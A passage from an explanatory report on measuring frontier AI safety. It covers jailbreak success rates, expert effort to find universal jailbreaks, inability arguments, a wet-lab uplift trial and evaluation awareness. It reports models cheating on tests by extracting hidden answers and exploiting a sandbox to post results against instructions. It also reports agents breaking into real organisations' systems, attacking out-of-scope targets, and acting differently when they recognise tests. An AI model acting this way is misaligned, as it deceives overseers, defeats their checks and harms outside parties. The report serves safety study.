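The prompts discussed so far came from testers who were mostly interested in ordinary use. An attacker chooses prompts because they might work, and can keep trying. The usual measure of robustness to attack is the attack success rate, the share of hostile attempts that get a system to produce prohibited output or take a prohibited action, under stated rules for attempts and scoring.

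The number of attempts a test allows can affect the result more than anything else. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.001, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
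|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The row is only an illustration because real attempts are not independent. If a model always refuses a certain request, repeating it 1,000 times will not help. OpenAI also has classifiers and account checks behind the model's refusals, and an account that it closes after ten suspicious requests does not get 1,000 attempts. But a developer that relies on these protections should test them and state the number.

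Researchers often ignore the number of attempts when they compare attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for one attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for another. The first attack got 392 tries at each request, and the second got only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

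They also ran their own experiment on a small Llama 2 model, repeating 160 plain requests without any attack technique. At one setting, 50 tries per request produced at least one answer that the grader counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack techniques on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but much of a technique's apparent power may come from repetition.

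Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that are together enough for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate, for example, would not be meaningful. For attacks, testers should state what counts as success, which harmful goals they sampled, and what resources and information the attacker had.

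The second condition is measurement validity, which means that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Either the prompts or the grader can make a test invalid. One widely used set of "harmful" requests includes a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a company's policy would forbid a model to answer. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A model that answers the other nine may look unsafe even though it is only giving useful answers.

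Most of this evidence comes from academic studies of old models, and a developer can avoid the worst mistakes when it compares two of its own models. OpenAI's refusal rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol can be meaningfully compared if both models faced the same requests the same number of times and the grader was equally accurate on both. The attacks should also include some that neither model was trained to resist. OpenAI partly addresses this in its safety overview for Astra, which mentions new rounds of automated attacks as well as retests of known ones.

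A single successful attack can also be informative, even without a success rate. If a tester gets working instructions for a dangerous weapon, the system can produce them, even if the tester chose the other prompts badly. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red-teaming, but they object to treating a count of successes as a measurement when nobody has specified what it measures.

AISI and *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* both report that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten defences that had passed fixed tests. A high pass rate on a fixed set of tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand deliberate attack. Testing that claim requires people who try new attacks when the old ones fail.

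### How much expert effort safeguards withstand

If skilled attackers nearly always succeed eventually, it makes more sense to ask how long they need. AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

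Computer Weekly reports that the time required rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. In AISI's most striking comparison, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. This is real progress, but a 40-fold increase from ten minutes still comes to less than seven hours.

The fortyfold rise was for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found that protection varies hugely with the provider and the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, the speaker attributes the improvement to companies' targeted investment in classifiers and training. Greater capability alone does not seem to make models harder to attack. One model resisted attacks for about five hours on requests in a narrow category of biological misuse, but the speaker says its protection was weaker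 elsewhere. A developer that quotes only its best-defended category will give a misleading impression of the whole product.

The most recent published time is from May 2026, when The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This figure does not extend the biological trend, because it concerns a different kind of request on a different system, but it suggests that expert attackers could still get past a leading developer's safeguards within a working day.

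It is also hard to judge how dangerous a model is from the hours experts need to jailbreak it. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI's testers prototypes of its defences, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. A criminal without such help would probably need longer. But only one person has to find a universal jailbreak. Once it is public, thousands of people can use it in minutes until the developer fixes it. AISI adds that getting a model to comply may not indicate the level of risk, because the answer could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

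Anthropic and partners in its Glasswing programme have drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that would record some of these differences. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and how broad the gain is. Testers who adopted such a scale could report how long it took to find a serious jailbreak and leave trivial ones out of the count.

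Robustness can also be measured in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold under identical test conditions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

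### What a good figure supports

FAR.AI's result is a lower bound on what its own attackers would have to spend. Someone with $50,000 might succeed, and so might someone with $500 and a better idea. Likewise, a good robustness figure can show at most that the testers, with the effort they made, found no failure in the version of the system they tested.

A developer might write that ten experts spent 200 hours each attacking a named version of the model through an ordinary customer account, with all filters switched on, and got no working attack code. The developer would also report how many attempts they made, how the grader decided what counted as working code, and how many planted violations the grader caught. A reader could then judge how 2,000 hours compares with the time a real attacker would spend.

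For ordinary use, the developer can state a failure rate with an upper bound, using the rule of three if it found no failures. The bound applies to the kinds of request, languages and conversation lengths tested. Chan warns that the difference between 95% and 98% adherence may be meaningless, and that different developers' scores may not be comparable even when the behaviours have the same name. Pressure to publish good scores could also lead companies to write vaguer specifications or leave out the behaviours that are hardest to train.

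Few published figures come with enough detail to support even a limited conclusion about robustness. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) find in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that developers usually withhold the prompts and scoring rules behind their refusal rates. A reader who sees that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests therefore does not know what the requests were or what counted as a refusal.

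## What it takes to show that a model cannot do serious harm

If a model is too weak to help with a particular harm, its developer does not need it to refuse reliably. For example, a criminal who jailbreaks a model to look for security flaws gains nothing if the model cannot find them. This is the inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to.

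The inability argument is attractive because it needs no assumptions about who the users are or whether the filters work. Developers relied on it heavily for years. In 2024, AISI wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to address them. It expected that much stronger models might need different arguments. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had given up the inability argument for some of the harms that worried them most.

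### From a harm to a score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at GovAI and AISI, sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. At each step, the developer replaces an untestable claim with a narrower, testable one.

The developer begins with scenarios, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer tests at least the easiest scenarios, assuming that a model too weak for those is unlikely to be a concern in the others. This assumption is less reliable for AI than for people, because a model may fail at something an apprentice finds easy and succeed at something much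 harder.

The list of scenarios may also be incomplete. Governments keep some attack methods secret, and AI may make new kinds of attack possible. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers monitor for new attacks after release and keep an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They concede that the harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

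Next, the developer identifies the skills that the attacker needs but lacks, which here are finding a flaw and writing code that exploits it. If the model cannot supply one of these skills, the attack should fail at that point. But the attacker may be able to get the skill elsewhere, perhaps by buying the code from another criminal.

A developer cannot safely test a model on a working power station, so it needs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that call for the same skills. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, where the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. These are easy to mark, but they may be unlike real infrastructure. Testers under commercial pressure may also choose tasks that the model does badly on. Separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws may not show what the model can do when it combines the two.

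A score means little unless the developer knows how well people do on the same tasks. Suppose non-experts with internet access solve 10% of them and apprentices solve 40%. The developer could then claim that the model cannot do serious harm if non-experts using it score below 40%. But if they score 30% on 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 13 points, so their true score could be above 40%. The 40% threshold may also be wrong, because volunteers in a study have different motives from real attackers.

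Finally, the developer runs the test, either by measuring how much better people do the tasks with the model (an uplift study) or by letting the model attempt the tasks as an agent. Goemans and colleagues think agent tests are important because someone with technical skills could build an agent that achieves more than they could by chatting with the model.

The template treats every claim as simply true or false, but suggests adding probabilities. If an argument has five independent links and each is 90% likely to hold, there is only a 59% chance that they all do. The other 41% is the probability that the argument fails to show the model is harmless. It is not the probability of a disaster, since the model may be harmless even if the argument fails.

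### When a low score is wrong

A model may get a low score because it lacks a skill or because the testers failed to bring it out. The simplest mistake is to count refusals as failures. If a model refuses half of a set of hacking tasks, those refusals don't show whether it could do them. Testers therefore need a version without refusal training and with the filters off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that guardrails may hide a model's true ability from outsiders who can test only the commercial product.

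Tools and repeated attempts can also change the result, and an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked needs only one success. Thorough elicitation also involves training the model further on examples of the task and giving it software that helps it plan. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep testing until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement.

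How much testing effort is enough depends on the attacker in the scenario. Testers can reasonably imitate a hobbyist in a few days, but a government may be able to train the model on a private database of software flaws that testers cannot replicate. One precaution is to set the threshold well below the level of real danger, which also allows for better tools that people build after the release.

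A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be capable of this. Their main check is to train the model further on correct solutions, which should reveal a skill it is hiding. This check can fail if the solutions are poor examples for that model to learn from.

### When a high score is wrong

High scores can mislead too, because someone who gives the right answer on a computer may still kill the cells when doing the work in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped to run a laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models beat novices with only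 the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Previous hands-on studies had been very small or short, including a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

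Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the results cannot be due to those filters.

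The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

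Other results were more favourable to the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

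### What the trial settles

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent virologists. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Both groups did much worse, and the predicted gap did not appear. Based on the pooled estimate, the average gain on this kind of task was also unlikely to be more than about 2.6-fold.

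The participants' records suggest why models that answer exam questions well did not help more. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image, though images could have helped the model identify a problem. However, people who uploaded more images or used the models more did no better at growing cells.

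The trial does not rule out that the models helped with the core sequence. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's 6.6% to roughly 12%. They had planned the trial around much higher success rates. A developer could not cite the 5.2% and 6.6% as proof that the models were unable to help, because these rates are based on too few successes to be precise.

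The trial also left out steps a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a larger effect in the trial would not have translated directly into danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

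The biggest gap is that the trial tested novices. A trained biologist can ask better questions and ignore bad advice, and may want help with a design rather than handling cells. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that experts can use agents to test and refine far more designs than before. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable.

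The models are also out of date. METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. But a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. If a trial found a problem, a company could then strengthen its safeguards, unless it had already published the model's weights.

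### A measurement at its ceiling

An inability argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do, so it needs tests that the model fails. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

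| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do, and discarding it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

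Cheating distorts the estimate so much because METR has very few hard tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. If a model passed all five, METR could say with 95% confidence only that it would succeed on more than about 55% of similar tasks. Losing one of the five to cheating would lower that to 47%.

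METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This judgement was reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a low score on a hard test would be. A trend is least reliable for a model that breaks from it, and such models are the most important ones to catch with an inability test.

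### Astra reaches the highest threshold

In cybersecurity, OpenAI used the inability argument at successive capability levels. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability, but it could still say that its models were below "Critical". It also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. A model reaches Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

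In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This was the right way to treat the uncertainty, because a developer that relies on a model's inability to do serious harm has to show that the model is below the threshold. If it can't, the argument fails, even if nobody has shown that the model is above the threshold.

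On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Besides the attack on a hardened browser, the model had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI's experts had to use judgement. But a few successes like these are much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a few failures would be that it lacks one.

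Astra has reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, so OpenAI cannot cite a threshold to argue that the model is unable to do serious harm. Later results do not suggest that this argument will work again. Zvi quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised model released in November, wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166 with the same testing software.

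### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has given up only part of the inability argument for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. To reach CB-2, a model would have to be able to replace the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in July 2026, and it also deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model.

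The company can treat a model as CB-1 without a trial showing that novices can make a weapon with it. It only has to stop claiming that they can't and apply the safeguards it would need if they could. This is sensible when a trial takes longer than the time between model releases. The modest results from 2025 therefore do not contradict the classification.

The remaining claim, that the models are below CB-2, has become harder to defend. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic said it held the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, released in September, "with some uncertainty".

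A model can therefore seriously help a weapons programme and still fall short of CB-2, so the threshold's wording matters. Anthropic changed that wording in version 3.3 of its safety policy, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms. The old version was about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but if the tracker's account is accurate, a model that greatly helps an expert-backed team without replacing its best scientist might have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one.

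The evidence is also hard to check. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the decision depended on evaluations carried out by people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was an RNA design task from May. Using experts makes sense, since no simple quiz can show whether a model could replace one. But the result then depends on which experts Anthropic chose and how hard they tried, and nobody can rerun their judgement on the next model as they could an automated test.

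### What has to replace inability

Goemans and colleagues describe two other arguments a developer can make about a capable model. One is control, the claim that safeguards prevent the model from doing the harm. The other is trustworthiness, the claim that the model will consistently behave well even though it could do the harm.

OpenAI needs both for Astra because criminals might misuse the model and it might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

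Anthropic made a similar change in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The safety of that release depended on how well the block worked.

These failures matter more once a model is capable. Astra did not refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests, which would have been mostly harmless if it could not write a working attack.

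## Why behaviour in tests may not carry over to use

Most evidence that a capable model and its safeguards will prevent serious harm comes from tests, so the developer has to infer that a system that behaved well in tests will also behave well in use.

A model's behaviour in tests may not carry over to use for three reasons. People may give the system inputs that the testers did not try. The system may have different tools, permissions or filters in real use. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Testers can partly address the first two problems by copying real conditions more closely. The third is harder to address because a more capable model can recognise a test from fewer clues.

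### Predicting use from real conversations

Testers usually choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. These prompts help reveal bad behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how common it will be, because users rarely type them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an alternative tried at OpenAI. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools.

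The researchers compared these forecasts with what the models did after release. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts based on replayed conversations got the direction of change right in 12 of them. Forecasts based on prompts that had caused trouble in the past were right in seven, barely better than chance.

Forecasts of the exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming tasks that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

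Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, such as in how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For ordinary chat, differences in the system around the model caused more error than changes in what people asked. The main experiments left out programming agents and simulated one reply at a time, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works alone for hours.

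### Agents that keep trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring and found failures that its tests had missed. In one exercise, the model was asked to find a faster way to train a small language model, and OpenAI told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The exercise's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub.

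Earlier models had given up on that step, so they behaved well partly because they lacked persistence. Their behaviour was therefore a poor guide to how a more persistent model would behave. A ten-minute test also cannot reveal a failure that takes an hour to develop.

Two AISI studies from 2026 measured how often agents exceed their instructions. AISI switched safeguards off in both. In the first, from July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. With so few runs, the true share of runs with such actions could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. In the second, a simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

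Neither result is a rate for a released product. That rate depends on three things:

> harmful actions per task = Pr(the situation arises) × Pr(the model acts on it) × Pr(the safeguards fail to stop it)

AISI measured how often Astra attempts an attack in situations AISI had designed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one customer task in 100,000 puts Astra in a comparable position and its safeguards miss one attempt in ten. Attacks would then get through in about three tasks in 10 million, a millionth of the rate in the simulation. AISI did not set out to find the real values of those two numbers. The rate of attempts could also differ in use, because a real customer, unlike AISI's automated reply, can refuse permission. AISI's figures are most useful as a measure of how much the safeguards have to prevent.

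### Tests that reached the real world

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They carried out more than 17,000 operations and nobody noticed at the time, according to *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, and only secondarily trying to steal the answers.

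Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured, some as early as April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are evidence about whether a test is sealed off from the world. They happened during tests, so they don't show a model passing its tests and then misbehaving in use. They also weaken a common reason for ignoring bad behaviour in artificial tests, which is that the model may know the situation isn't real. An agent can damage a real company even if it treats the company as part of an exercise.

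Ordinary customers rarely set an agent a hacking task, so the breaches do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use. But customers do give agents goals that are easier to reach by breaking a rule.

### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model's chain of thought mentions being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and OpenAI reported such a count for part of o3's training. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 identified that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% early in this training run to 20.6% by the end.

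The training run was meant to make o3 more capable and included no alignment tests, so o3 did not learn to spot such tests by practising on them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the same run for a broader habit called "metagaming", which means reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when this is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming increased over the run in tests of both capability and alignment, even where the model's reasoning did not get longer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that it helps a model score well in many kinds of training. If so, developers will keep producing it by accident.

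Counting how often a model mentions being judged is difficult because its wording can change. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice.

Models other than o3, including some from developers other than OpenAI, also recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and other experts, concluded that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, which could allow dangerous abilities to go unnoticed before release. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

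On 3 December 2026, OpenAI published *How we measure alignment*, an account of its methods and their weaknesses. OpenAI said that its models get better at detecting tests with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models detect inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke them, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may seem fake to the next. Models can also recognise a replayed conversation as a test if the simulated tools behave oddly.

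When models can recognise tests, it is hard to compare one version with the next. OpenAI's system card, as Zvi quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. The newer model may behave just as well as the old one, or it may behave worse and recognise more of the tests. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critic's review of the earlier card, asks OpenAI to write "better on the evals" if that is what it means, which would be more accurate.

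A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks for signs inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator uses interpretability tools, which turn some of the model's internal activity into readable form, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts link awareness of the test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

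cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without the direction and size of the effect, a reader cannot tell how much to adjust the other results.

### What awareness does to test results

A simple model shows why the effect matters. Let t be the share of tests that a model takes for tests, and r the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Suppose it misbehaves at rate m when it thinks it is in a test and at rate n when it doesn't. If tests and real use are otherwise the same, then:

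> misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in tests = (t − r) × (n − m)

A model might recognise 80% of tests and mistake 10% of real tasks for tests. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't, it will misbehave in 2.8% of tests and 9.1% of real tasks. If its suspicion doesn't affect how often it misbehaves, the two rates will be equal, however many tests it recognises.

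Testers can estimate n − m by changing what the model believes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, an environment that offers an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But even the 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it suspects nothing, because it may already have suspected a test in some of those runs. If it did so in half of them, and suspicion had the same effect as the added line, it must have cheated in 61% of the rest.

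Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and at similar moments in real programming work. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

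The models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly worked out that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for one.

Hsu and Arnesen then checked whether these beliefs caused the difference. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the correct objective and telling it a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is limited because they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

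Apollo Research and OpenAI found an even larger effect when they trained beliefs into a model, according to 钛媒体. They took two copies of a version of o3 from late in its training and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying, while the company's leaders value honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although the task required editing it. The copy taught that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy.

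A model like this could pass an honesty test because it predicts that the test will reward honesty. Passing would then give little assurance about its honesty in real work, where it may predict that something else counts as success. However, the 87% figure comes from an unfinished version of an old model, so it is not an estimate for any current product.

### Removing the signs

A developer might try to solve the problem by removing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed some internal signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an experiment that Hobbhahn of Apollo Research discusses in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When it suppressed a pattern of activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the tests.

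Suppressing the internal patterns that represent a model's suspicion of being tested is a useful way to check a test result, but the model may still recognise the test. Anthropic could suppress only the patterns it had found, and others may represent the same suspicion. Suppression can also disturb unrelated reasoning, so the higher rate of misbehaviour during suppression is not necessarily the rate in use.

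Training the model to stop mentioning tests is riskier. If a developer penalises a model for writing "this looks like a test", the model can avoid the penalty by recognising the test without saying so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against signals from inside the model could also teach it to avoid detection.

The signs may disappear even without such a penalty. In one test, o3 had an opportunity to falsify a log. Late in its capability training, it showed metagaming in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. The released version showed metagaming in 2.7% of runs and misbehaved in 0.7%. Alignment training may have given o3 better reasons for behaving well, or it may have taught o3 not to write down its reasoning about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to distinguish these two explanations.

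### Reasons for some confidence

The most worrying explanation of a good test result is that the model has a hidden long-term aim and behaves well so that its developer will release it. Such a model would have a reason to behave well in every test it recognised. There is little sign of such an aim so far. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks to serve a very long-term goal beyond the task, which he called really good news.

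Mallen's point does not rule out models that game the task in front of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a long-term goal, only an interest in how a test was scored. His judgement also applies to current models. In the same report, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. If Selsam is right, it will become harder to confirm that Mallen's reassuring judgement still holds for new models.

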